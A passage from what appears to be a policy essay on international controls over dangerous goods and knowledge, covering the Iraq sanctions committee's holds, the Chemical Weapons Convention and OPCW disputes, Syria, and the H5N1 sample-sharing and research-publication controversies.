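Unlike the attacks on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites, the trade sanctions on Iraq had the Security Council's approval. The Council imposed them in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in 1991, and the Council then kept the sanctions in place to make Iraq give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A Council committee in New York decided what Iraq could lawfully buy abroad until the sanctions ended in 2003, after the United States and its allies had overthrown Saddam Hussein.

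### The 661 Committee

Resolution 661 banned nearly all trade with Iraq, but exempted medicine and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. The 661 Committee, which had the same fifteen member states as the Security Council, ruled on exemptions. In *Invisible War*, the philosopher Joy Gordon (2012) reconstructed the committee's work from confidential minutes and interviews with diplomats.

The committee acted by consensus, so a single objection could stop a shipment. It met in private and regularly gave its minutes only to the five permanent members, according to Gordon's *Due Process and the Iraq Sanctions* (2016). Iraq could not attend, and UN agencies such as UNICEF almost never could. Iraq had been importing about two-thirds of its food, but in the first months of the sanctions the United States, Britain and France held that food could go there only after proof of famine or near-famine.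 Cuba and Yemen replied that civilians have a right to food in any circumstances. The three Western states withheld consent, so the committee allowed no food shipments until March 1991.

Coalition bombing had wrecked Iraq's power stations and water plants. Under the Oil for Food Programme, which began in December 1996, Iraq could sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on civilian goods, but the UN held the money. A company that wanted to sell Iraq a water pump applied through its government's mission to the UN. Any member of the UN sanctions committee could then put the contract "on hold", which stopped it indefinitely without formally rejecting it. The committee later let UN officials approve most food themselves, but it continued to examine equipment for water, electricity and other services.

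In July 2002 the backlog of contracts on hold was at or near its peak, with 2,200 contracts worth almost $5.5 billion, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Weekly Update* (2002). By then the UN had approved about $35.8 billion in contracts. Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002) reported in February 2002 that the United States had placed nearly all the holds. Britain was a distant second. In March 2001 it had joined in about $400 million of the $3.3 billion in American holds.

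These totals understate the effect of the holds, because one missing part can make a whole system useless. Gordon's *Cool War*, an article for Harper's, describes how Iraq was allowed to buy a sewage-treatment plant but not the generator needed to run it. In a 2000 report quoted at the time by the campaign group CASI, Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that the electricity contracts on hold covered the most critical components, which left much of the equipment already delivered "inoperable".

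Shortages resulted from a lack of money as well as from holds. In the same week of July 2002, another 1,001 approved contracts, worth about $2 billion, had no funding because oil revenue had fallen. Iraq had sometimes suspended its exports in protest. Gordon also blames the United States and Britain. To stop Iraq from collecting illegal surcharges, they delayed setting the price of its oil until after buyers had taken it, and few buyers wanted oil at an unknown price.

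### The dispute over vaccines

Gordon writes that in early 2001 the United States had put on hold $280 million in medical supplies that Iraq was trying to buy, including incubators, heart equipment, and vaccines against hepatitis, tetanus and diphtheria. American officials argued that the vaccines contained weakened live cultures that Iraq might use to grow a dangerous strain for a weapon. European biological-weapons experts said this was impossible.

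In March, France complained to the Security Council about the vaccine holds, which its envoy called "incomprehensible", according to Reuters' *UN Wants Civilian Imports to Iraq* (2001). The American ambassador, James Cunningham, replied that his government had blocked only two vaccine contracts, so holds could not explain the shortage. Annan had just attributed the shortage to late orders, irregular deliveries and holds.

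Gordon says that the United States abruptly announced it was lifting the holds after the press reported them. In June the committee approved four vaccine contracts worth $10.48 million, on condition that UN observers closely monitor how Iraq used the vaccines (UN News, *Iraq*). The following March, Iraq's news agency accused the United States and Britain of holding up measles vaccine. An American official replied that there were no such holds, that the committee had approved four million doses the previous June, and that Iraq had submitted no new contracts for the vaccine (Domowitz 2002, *State Department Says Iraq Obstructs UN Oil-for-Food Program*).

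Both governments were therefore partly responsible for the shortage. The UN office attributed the vaccines' approval in June to the committee's growing confidence in its observers. But the observers had been working in Iraq for about four years by then, so it is hard to see why monitoring could not have made the vaccines acceptable in February.

The committee already had a good precedent for monitoring goods with both civilian and military uses. Chlorine purifies water but can also serve as a chemical weapon. Gordon reports that UN staff tracked every canister until it was empty, so deliveries continued regularly. Yet in 2001, during a drought, the United States blocked water tankers because they might carry chemical weapons, although UN weapons inspectors did not object to the tankers.

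### Reasons for suspicion

The restricting states had good reason to distrust Iraq. It had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens. For years it denied that it had ever had a biological weapons programme and told inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. In 1995 it admitted producing anthrax there. Inspectors left the country in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, so nobody could check suspect factories during the years when the backlog grew fastest.

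In March 2000, Cunningham explained to the Council why the United States had about 1,000 holds in place (*Ambassador Cunningham's Security Council Remarks on Iraq*, Washington File, 2000). More than a third were waiting for information from the supplier, nearly 400 were over dual-use concerns, and 166 involved companies linked to breaches of the sanctions. American officials had received information on 339 but had not yet reviewed it. Some of these categories must overlap, because they add up to well over 1,000. The United States had also just re-examined about 90 holds, starting with those it found most questionable, and was releasing about 70 of them.

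Cunningham blamed Iraq's government for the suffering, saying it ordered too little food, smuggled oil to escape UN control of the money and built palaces instead of schools. Britain added that Iraqi bureaucracy was delaying $1.1 billion of approved goods, according to Hansard (2000). Peter van Walsum, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the committee, broadly agreed. He told the UN Security Council's *4120th Meeting* (2000) that Iraq repeatedly blocked improvements to prove that only an end to sanctions would help. He also called the number of holds "intolerably high".

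Events in 2001 and 2002 make it hard to believe Cunningham's assurance to the Council that political priorities played no role in American holds. Gordon reports that the United States, while seeking votes for sanctions reform, released $80 million in Chinese contracts, including radio equipment it had blocked as dual-use. Russia refused to support the reform, and the United States put holds on nearly all of Iraq's contracts with Russian companies. When Russia changed its position in 2002, the United States released $740 million worth. MERIP's *Willful Blindness* (2010), a review of Gordon's book by a Middle East research group, also describes such trades.

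China's change of vote did not make radios less useful to an army. By Buchanan and Keohane's test of integrity, letting that vote affect the restrictions is worse than consistently applying an overcautious policy.

### Resolution 1409

Until May 2002, a Security Council member that objected to a contract could keep it on hold indefinitely. That month the Council adopted Resolution 1409, which let Iraq import any civilian product that was not on a published Goods Review List. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) describes the procedure. Weapons inspectors and the IAEA had ten working days to check each application, and it counted as approved if they did nothing. Listed items went to the committee, which had another ten working days, and were also approved if it did not respond. Anyone refusing an item had to explain why, and the applicant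 could ask for reconsideration.

UN experts then began reviewing the old holds. Gordon reports that very few of the blocked goods were on the list or justified the original concern, and that the UN released hundreds of contracts within months. This is probably the best evidence that many of the holds had been unnecessary, because the list was long and the United States had helped write it.

After the reform, a committee member could still refuse a listed item. Gordon suspects that the reform was partly meant to hide the American role by issuing refusals in the committee's name. Only the mission or UN agency that had submitted an application could appeal, so an Iraqi hospital could not. Syria voted for the resolution but objected that the sanctions had no end date. The Council could lift them only by passing another resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

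### The half-million figure

Critics often said that the sanctions had killed half a million children. The number comes from a 1999 UNICEF survey. UNICEF directly supervised the survey in the autonomous Kurdish north, but Saddam Hussein's government supplied the interviewers in the centre and south. An analysis of the data put deaths before the age of five at 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s and 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. Even if the data were accurate, the figure was the difference between actual deaths and a projection that assumed continued improvement, and its causes included the 1991 war and Iraq's own government as well as the sanctions.

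*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) argues that the survey data were also false. It compares the 1999 results with surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011, which together covered about 75,000 households. Each asked women about all the children they had borne, so the answers reached back into the 1990s. All three put child mortality at around 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s and showed only a slight rise after 1990. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Iraqi officials rigged the 1999 data, during either the interviews or the data entry, to turn world opinion against the sanctions. The UN has since revised its own estimates.

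Some campaigners against the sanctions reject this finding, including GICJ in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. Surveys that ask about the past do miss some deaths. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected theirs had, and sent interviewers back to every household, but the rates were still low. If the 1999 figure were right, three separate surveys would each have missed roughly two-thirds of the children who died.

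Both opponents and supporters of American policy relied on the false data. Annan cited the survey to the Security Council, and Gordon repeated the half-million figure in 2002. Cunningham pointed out that child mortality was much lower in the north than in the rest of Iraq, although both were under the same sanctions, and inferred that Saddam's government was to blame. Tony Blair told a British inquiry in 2010 that the invasion had cut child mortality from 130 per 1,000 to 40. He thought the earlier rate meant about 90,000 deaths a year. With the same number of births, a rate of 40 would mean about 28,000 deaths, but the rate was already roughly 40 before the invasion.

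Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the sanctions greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, and think that food rationing probably softened the effect. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) reports that annual output per person fell from around $3,500 to under $700, though the bombing contributed to the fall and Iraqi statistics should be treated with caution. Millions of people became much poorer and lived for years with unreliable water and electricity, and holds on spare parts prolonged those conditions. Some people very probably died as a result, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

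### Proportionality

A restriction is proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive for the danger it averts. It should also do no more harm than necessary, which is why the monitoring of chlorine matters. Before blocking parts for a water plant, officials could have weighed the likely deaths from disease against the lower chance of a biological attack, much as a defender of the 2026 war might weigh its deaths against a lower chance of a nuclear attack. They would have had to guess at the numbers, but they would have considered both sides.

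American officials apparently did not weigh the risk of proliferation against the harm to Iraqi civilians. In Gordon's *Sanctioning Death in Iraq*, van Walsum recalls asking them to overlook a very remote military use when holding up the goods would be disastrous for public health. They told him that even the slightest risk of proliferation was unacceptable in Iraq. A State Department official said that considering humanitarian consequences "was not our job".

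There is a case for this strictness, because a state can build a weapons programme from ordinary parts that each look harmless. A thousand approvals that each carry a tiny risk may add up to a large one. But the harm from refusals also adds up. A town can manage without one pump or one length of pipe, but not without pumps, pipes and electricity together. Officials who consider the combined risk of approvals should also consider this combined harm.

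Margaret O'Brien Steinfels, replying to Gordon, argues that the real alternative to sanctions was war. She also notes that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in 2003, which she credits to the sanctions. This is a serious defence of controlling Iraq's oil money and keeping out military goods. It is a much weaker defence of blocking equipment for making yogurt, because nobody would have invaded Iraq over that equipment.

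Intention also affects the judgement. A child's illness is an unwanted side effect if an official blocks a vaccine to prevent a biological weapon, but civilian hardship is intended if the official wants to keep the country poor so that its people or army will overthrow the ruler. Gordon argues that the United States wanted sanctions to bring down Saddam, a goal the Security Council never adopted. According to Schroth's review of *Invisible War* (2022), she does not think the policy met the legal definition of genocide, because American officials did not intend mass death as such.

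Saddam could have spared his people much of this suffering by cooperating, and his guilt was enormous. But everyone else still had duties to Iraqi civilians, just as police surrounding a kidnapper may refuse him a car but must think about the hostages before cutting off the water.

### Proof and reasons

The Security Council required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, which was fair because the government had lied to inspectors and held most of the evidence. Requiring a supplier of hospital ventilators to prove that the machines could never serve a military purpose was much less fair, because no amount of evidence can rule out every imaginable use. Gordon describes a company that spent two years answering American questions about medical equipment before the United States changed its reason for the hold.

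A better rule would divide the burden of proof. The supplier knows what a pump is made of and can reasonably be asked to disclose it. A state that wants to block the pump should then have to explain how it could plausibly contribute to a weapon and why monitoring would not be enough. It should also have to do so by a deadline, because delay did almost no harm to the United States but considerable harm to Iraqis. An American official who approved a dangerous item might ruin his career, while one who wrongly blocked a water pipe would probably face no consequences.

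Secrecy can be necessary, as with Bostrom's imaginary ban on physics, but the Goods Review List suggests that it was seldom needed for Iraq. The restricting states agreed to publish the list, so every supplier could see which goods were suspect. Written reasons also let outsiders notice when a reason changes or does not fit the goods. American officials relented on vaccines soon after they had to defend the holds in public.

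Giving reasons for a hold is of limited use if the people affected have no one to respond to. The committee could have let UNICEF speak for Iraqi patients at its meetings, and an independent panel could have reviewed long holds. Annan asked for a review mechanism in March 2000. Iraqis harmed by a mistaken hold had no body to hear their claims, although the Council had created one for victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. By 2003 that body had paid those victims close to $20 billion from Iraqi oil revenue.

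## The Chemical Weapons Convention: the same ban for every state

Most governments have renounced chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Every member promises never to make, keep or use chemical weapons and to destroy any it has. No members have a special status like that of the five nuclear-weapon states. If restrictions are objectionable because they exempt powerful states, that objection should not apply to this treaty.

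### What members must do

A new member has thirty days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. The original members had to destroy both within ten years, while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. Each state pays to destroy its own weapons and normally pays for the inspectors' work on them too.

Inspectors also visit ordinary factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, and a member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can become ink or mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes triethanolamine, an ingredient of shampoo and a precursor of nitrogen mustard, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. Inspectors must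 choose which Schedule 2 plants to visit in a way that owners cannot predict, and must give at least 48 hours' notice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first twenty-five years. The OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exemption the treaty does not contain.

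Each member has one vote in the OPCW's annual Conference, which elects the 41-member Council by region. No state has a permanent seat, although 16 seats normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Any member can defeat an amendment to the convention's main text by voting against it.

The trade rules favour members. Members may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to a state outside the treaty, as the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains, and since April 2000 they have had to withhold Schedule 2 chemicals too. This puts pressure on governments to join, but an excluded state can end its exclusion by accepting the same duties as everyone else, an option India did not have under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

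The convention has 193 members, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified it.

### The missed deadlines

Members had to destroy 20 per cent of their stocks within five years, 45 per cent within seven and everything by April 2007. By that date they had destroyed only about a quarter, according to SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011). The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years. In a statement carried in Scoop's *US Chemical Weapons Conv, Destruction Deadline* (2006), the United States asked for the latest possible date, 29 April 2012. Both the United States and Russia missed that date, and Russia finished in 2017. In 2011 the members had voted, with only Iran against, to let the late states continue destroying their stocks under closer reporting instead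 of declaring them in breach.

The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapons in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Two months earlier, Biden (2023), in *Statement from President Joe Biden Ahead of the Fifth Review Conference*, said the country was "leading by example", which was generous given the delay. All the stocks declared worldwide have now been destroyed. Ouvry, a French maker of protective equipment, puts the total at 72,304 tonnes.

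The delay had an innocent explanation. Nerve agents are dangerous to destroy, the treaty tells members to put safety and the environment first, and Americans living near the depots fought plans to burn the weapons. Inspectors monitored the remaining weapons, so the United States gained little militarily by being late. But other states might have been less patient with a weaker country. In September 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb Syria over chemical weapons, McBain (2013) pointed out in *Syria* that neither the United States nor Russia had met its own obligations.

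Still, the treaty set a deadline for destroying the weapons and inspectors counted what was left, so nobody could dispute that the two largest possessors were late. The five nuclear-weapon states have no deadline for disarming, so they can continue to argue that they are meeting their commitment to disarm.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005. Early in 2002 the American government decided that he had to leave. In the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, Bustani recalls that John Bolton, an American under-secretary of state, gave him 24 hours to resign. Bolton says he offered Bustani a dignified exit.

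Bustani refused. In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes and received 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, where a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and abstentions do not count. On 22 April 2002 the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 states in favour were about a third of the membership. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that many European governments and India voted with the United States, while Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against.

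The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of that year's dues if Bustani stayed. Diplomats later said Washington had warned that Japan would follow, and the two countries together paid almost half the budget. Under the treaty, a member loses its vote only when it owes two full years' contributions, so a large contributor can leave the organisation short of money for some time and keep voting.

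American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging money, trying to remove his Australian deputy and threatening punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him. The OPCW could carry out only 55 per cent of the inspections it had planned for 2002. Bustani blamed an inadequate budget that he said the United States had imposed.

Bustani believes that the real reason for his removal was Iraq, which he was encouraging to join the treaty. He argues that his inspectors would have found no chemical weapons there, which would have undermined the case for an invasion. Bolton replies that Bustani made this argument only after the invasion. But according to the Sun Journal, Bolton's office complained in March 2002 that Bustani was seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq, so Iraq was at least one of the grievances. Bustani probably overrates what his inspectors could have prevented.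 UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but the invasion still went ahead.

Bustani took the OPCW to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003), the tribunal called the Conference's reasons "extremely vague" and found that he had been given no procedural guarantee. It held that members could not dismiss a director-general at will, because that would leave international officials vulnerable to political pressure. It set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary and 50,000 euros in moral damages. By then an Argentine diplomat had the job, and Bustani did not ask for it back. The OPCW had to pay, so Brazil and the other states that had opposed the dismissal shared the cost.

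Governments need a way to remove an incompetent official, and the United States won the vote under the ordinary rules. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal after a fair hearing. But the treaty also forbids governments to influence the OPCW's staff in their duties, and a threat to the budget affects every inspector. Giving each state one vote offers limited protection when a single state can damage the whole organisation over the result.

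### The Australia Group

During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq made chemical weapons with materials bought largely from Western companies. In 1985 Australia invited other supplier states to coordinate their export controls. The resulting Australia Group is not based on a treaty. Its members, about forty countries and the European Union, agree on common lists of chemicals, equipment and disease agents, and each applies the lists through its own licensing law. Members have also agreed that if one of them refuses a sale, the others will consult it before making the same sale. The group admits new members by consensus, and China and Russia do not belong.

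Developing states argued that the group was no longer justified once the convention was in force. Article XI bars members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" in the treaty. In 1992, as negotiators were finishing the text, Australia promised on the group's behalf to review the controls, with the aim of removing them for members that fully complied, but the group kept them. A dye maker in Pakistan that opens its plant to OPCW inspectors may therefore still need a German licence to buy thiodiglycol. IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that some members regard even the word "nonproliferation" as part of a Western agenda for trade controls at the expense of the cooperation promised in Article XI.

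The group's defenders can point to the word "incompatible". The treaty also requires each member to ensure that chemicals leaving its territory go only to permitted uses, and licensing is an obvious way to do that. Joining the treaty does not prove good faith, as Syria later showed. These points probably answer the charge that the licences are illegal, but not the complaint about who decides, since Pakistan has a vote at the OPCW and none in the group. The suppliers could have let the OPCW review refused sales between treaty members, because its inspectors already know many of the plants. India criticised such supplier groups for years before joining this one in 2018.

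### Syria

In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the convention within weeks, under pressure from Russia and the United States and to avoid American air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). It hardly consented freely, but it took on the same duties as every other member. International teams had removed its declared stockpile by June 2014.

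Syria's declaration under the convention was incomplete. According to FDD (2021), an American think tank, the OPCW later determined that President Bashar al-Assad's government had resumed using chemical weapons in April 2014. A joint UN-OPCW inquiry was identifying those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017.

On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired about a hundred missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. The Security Council had not authorised the strikes, and OPCW inspectors were just arriving to investigate. Unlike the attacks on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites, these strikes responded to the actual use of a banned weapon. Britain argued that international law permits limited force to relieve extreme humanitarian suffering, a doctrine few other governments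 accept.

In 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine on Douma, so the three governments were probably right about who was guilty. But they had blamed the Syrian government and launched their strikes before the inspectors saw the site, and the United States had not yet finished destroying its own chemical weapons. No later attack was as deadly as Douma. The strikes may have helped, but the Syrian government also had less reason to use gas after it retook the town in the same month.

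OPCW members also got around Russia's veto by acting through the Conference, where no state has one. In June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, Russia's ally. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a step that L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* describes as unprecedented. But the suspension did not make Assad disclose his remaining weapons.

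Rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Two months later the new government received the OPCW's director-general in Damascus, after what the organisation called "11 years of obstruction" (Global Issues, *Syria*, 2025). Inspectors re-established a continuous presence, and in May 2026 the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared chemical weapons. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July (Eyon, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, 2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 24 November a new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the country's cooperation, the Syrian state news agency reported (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*,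 2026).

### Why an equal ban was possible

Strong states may have accepted an equal ban on chemical weapons because they gave up little. Soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits, the wind can blow gas back, and a state with precise bombs or nuclear weapons has other ways to do damage. According to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, a 2008 seminar in Paris concluded that the remaining stockpiles posed no threat of chemical warfare. This is weak evidence of what governments believed when they negotiated the treaty.

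American policy during the negotiations is better evidence. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed to keep 2 per cent of the American stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Other governments objected that this would divide members into haves and have-nots, as the nuclear treaty does. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, a few months after American-led forces had defeated Iraq without using chemical weapons. The United States asked for an exemption while it thought the weapons might be useful, and gave it up once it was confident it could manage without them. The objections may have mattered too, since insisting on the 2 per cent could have prevented agreement on the treaty.

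Equal treatment does more to explain why weaker states joined. India rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but it was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared a stockpile it had earlier denied having, and destroyed it by 2009. It faced the same rivals, China and Pakistan, in both cases. However, India cared much more about keeping a nuclear option than keeping mustard gas.

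The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a rough test of whether equal treatment persuades strong states to give up weapons they value. It too applies the same ban to every state, and no nuclear-armed state has joined, so equal treatment evidently does not persuade them. The strong states most likely agreed to the chemical weapons ban because those weapons had little military value to them. That does not explain why so many governments opened their chemical factories to inspectors, when many of the same governments have resisted stronger nuclear inspections. The other states probably accepted chemical inspections more readily because the strong states had to accept them too.

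A ban without exemptions lets a small state hold the United States to the rule that binds them both, as Iran tried to do over the missed deadlines. Their budgets, chemical industries and air forces remain unequal, and the ban can require a much larger sacrifice from one state than from another. A country with no nuclear weapons loses more of its power to deter an attack when it renounces nerve gas than the United States does. The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty* calls the Middle East "the hard nut" for the convention, and this difference is much of the reason. Egypt has long refused to join while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

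## Bird flu samples and research papers: who may hold the viruses and the knowledge

Between 2006 and 2012, governments and scientists had two disputes over H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. In the first, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the virus to the World Health Organization (WHO) because it expected vaccines made from them to go to richer countries. In the second, an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of research on how the virus spreads. Laboratories need flu viruses, and knowledge of how they behave, to protect people from flu, whereas few people need a nerve agent to protect themselves from nerve agents. Withholding flu samples or research can therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them.

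*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 577 officially confirmed human cases up to January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Some virologists thought the true death rate was much lower, because nobody was counting people with mild infections. Others defended a rate of 30 to 80 per cent. Nearly all the victims had caught the virus from birds, and health officials feared that it would change to spread easily between people.

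### Indonesia stops sharing samples

For about fifty years, national laboratories had sent flu samples to a WHO network without asking for anything in return. The network used them to track how the viruses were changing, and companies used them to make vaccines. Late in 2006 Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1, stopped sending samples. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces the decision to news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of the network's samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them.

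Indonesia complained that poor countries were giving away samples and then could not afford the vaccines made from them. It had good reason to expect little vaccine in a pandemic, because the world's factories could make far too few doses for everyone and rich countries could reserve theirs in advance. When a different flu strain caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries bought most of the early supply.

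The public health objection was that a pandemic might begin in Indonesia. Without recent samples, the WHO's laboratories could not tell whether the virus there was becoming more dangerous, keep diagnostic tests up to date or choose the right strain for a vaccine. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, written during the dispute, calls the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous for global public health". The refusal also endangered Indonesians and poor neighbouring countries that had done Indonesia no wrong, although some developing countries in the region sided with Indonesia.

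Indonesia claimed the samples as its sovereign property. It borrowed the argument from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets a state control access to the genetic resources in its territory and ask for a share of the benefits. Developing countries had wanted that treaty partly to stop foreign companies from profiting from plants that local people had cultivated and studied. Fidler thinks a virus fits this purpose badly, because H5N1 had invaded Indonesia, nobody there had nurtured it, and everyone wanted to be rid of it.

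The American government replied that the WHO's International Health Regulations obliged every state to share samples without preconditions. But the regulations require states to give the WHO "public health information", which is not expressly defined to include samples. They also came into force only in June 2007, months after the dispute began. Fidler sets out a respectable legal case for each side and observes that neither wanted a definitive answer. The others had to bargain with Indonesia because it had the samples.

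In May 2007 the WHO's members agreed to negotiate a system for sharing both viruses and benefits. Indonesia sent some samples that September, but the negotiations took another four years.

### The framework of 2011

The WHO's members adopted the *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* on 24 May 2011. Like some proposals for limiting AI, it includes benefit-sharing, but states receive the benefits for supplying virus samples rather than for going without a technology. Viruses and benefits are supposed to be "on an equal footing", but the promises about them are not equally firm. The Framework says states "should" provide samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, "as feasible", which creates no legal duty, while a company that wants the samples has to sign a binding contract.

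Under the WHO's standard contract, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10 per cent of the vaccine it produces during a pandemic, or reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices, though the WHO may negotiate either figure between 5 and 20 per cent. Two more options cover antiviral drugs in the same way. The last two are licences that let manufacturers in developing countries use the company's technology, either for a fair royalty or for free. A company can therefore meet the requirement by choosing both licences, without committing to supply any doses.

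Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, equivalent to half its running costs, according to WHO's *Influenza* (2024). The framework provided for a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million for containing the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic had begun. Governments were to urge manufacturers to donate the doses.

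In *"Milestone" virus/benefit-sharing agreement with shortcomings*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, Shashikant (2011) argued that 10 per cent was far too little for countries with 80 per cent of the world's people. Developing countries had wanted compulsory licences so they could make vaccines themselves. Shashikant blamed the United States in particular for resisting this to protect its companies.

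After fifteen years, the WHO had signed more than 100 contracts and secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. In 2006, poor countries had no guaranteed share. If the poorer 80 per cent of the world received only the 11 per cent and the richer 20 per cent received the rest, rich countries would have about 32 times as much vaccine per person. That is a worst case, since India, China and some other developing countries make their own vaccines. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. Their governments might stop them, as India did in 2021 when it held back exports of Covid-19 vaccine during its own outbreak.

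### Two papers on how the virus spreads

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a form of H5N1 that could spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done similar work. The American government had funded both studies, and the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

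American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board advises the government on research that someone could misuse, but it had no legal power over what the journals printed, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should remove the details needed to repeat the experiments before publishing. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board judged the risk of deliberate misuse to be greater than the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds, and that it worried less, at least initially, about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

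The board's chair denied that the board wanted to withhold the details from people with a legitimate need for them, or that the United States was trying to dominate a global issue (in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). But someone would have had to decide who had a legitimate need. One of the laboratories was Dutch, the journals had readers around the world, and *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no authority was able and willing to decide.

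The WHO held a meeting about the papers in Geneva in February 2012. The participants included both lead researchers, the journals, the funders and countries that had supplied the original viruses. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The panel was not neutral, because the researchers took part, but it gave some of the countries with outbreaks a voice, which the American board had not.

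The American government then asked its board to review revised versions of the papers, which had more information about how the viruses spread. At the end of March the board reversed itself and recommended publishing both papers in full, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Most of the board had decided that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns gave another reason for allowing publication: they had found no workable way to get the details to those who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". This second reason is worrying because, if the details could have helped someone start a pandemic, the lack of an agency was a reason to create one. The journals could have waited, since they could not take back a paper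 once they had published it. The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper evidently still thought it too dangerous.

### The Dutch export licence

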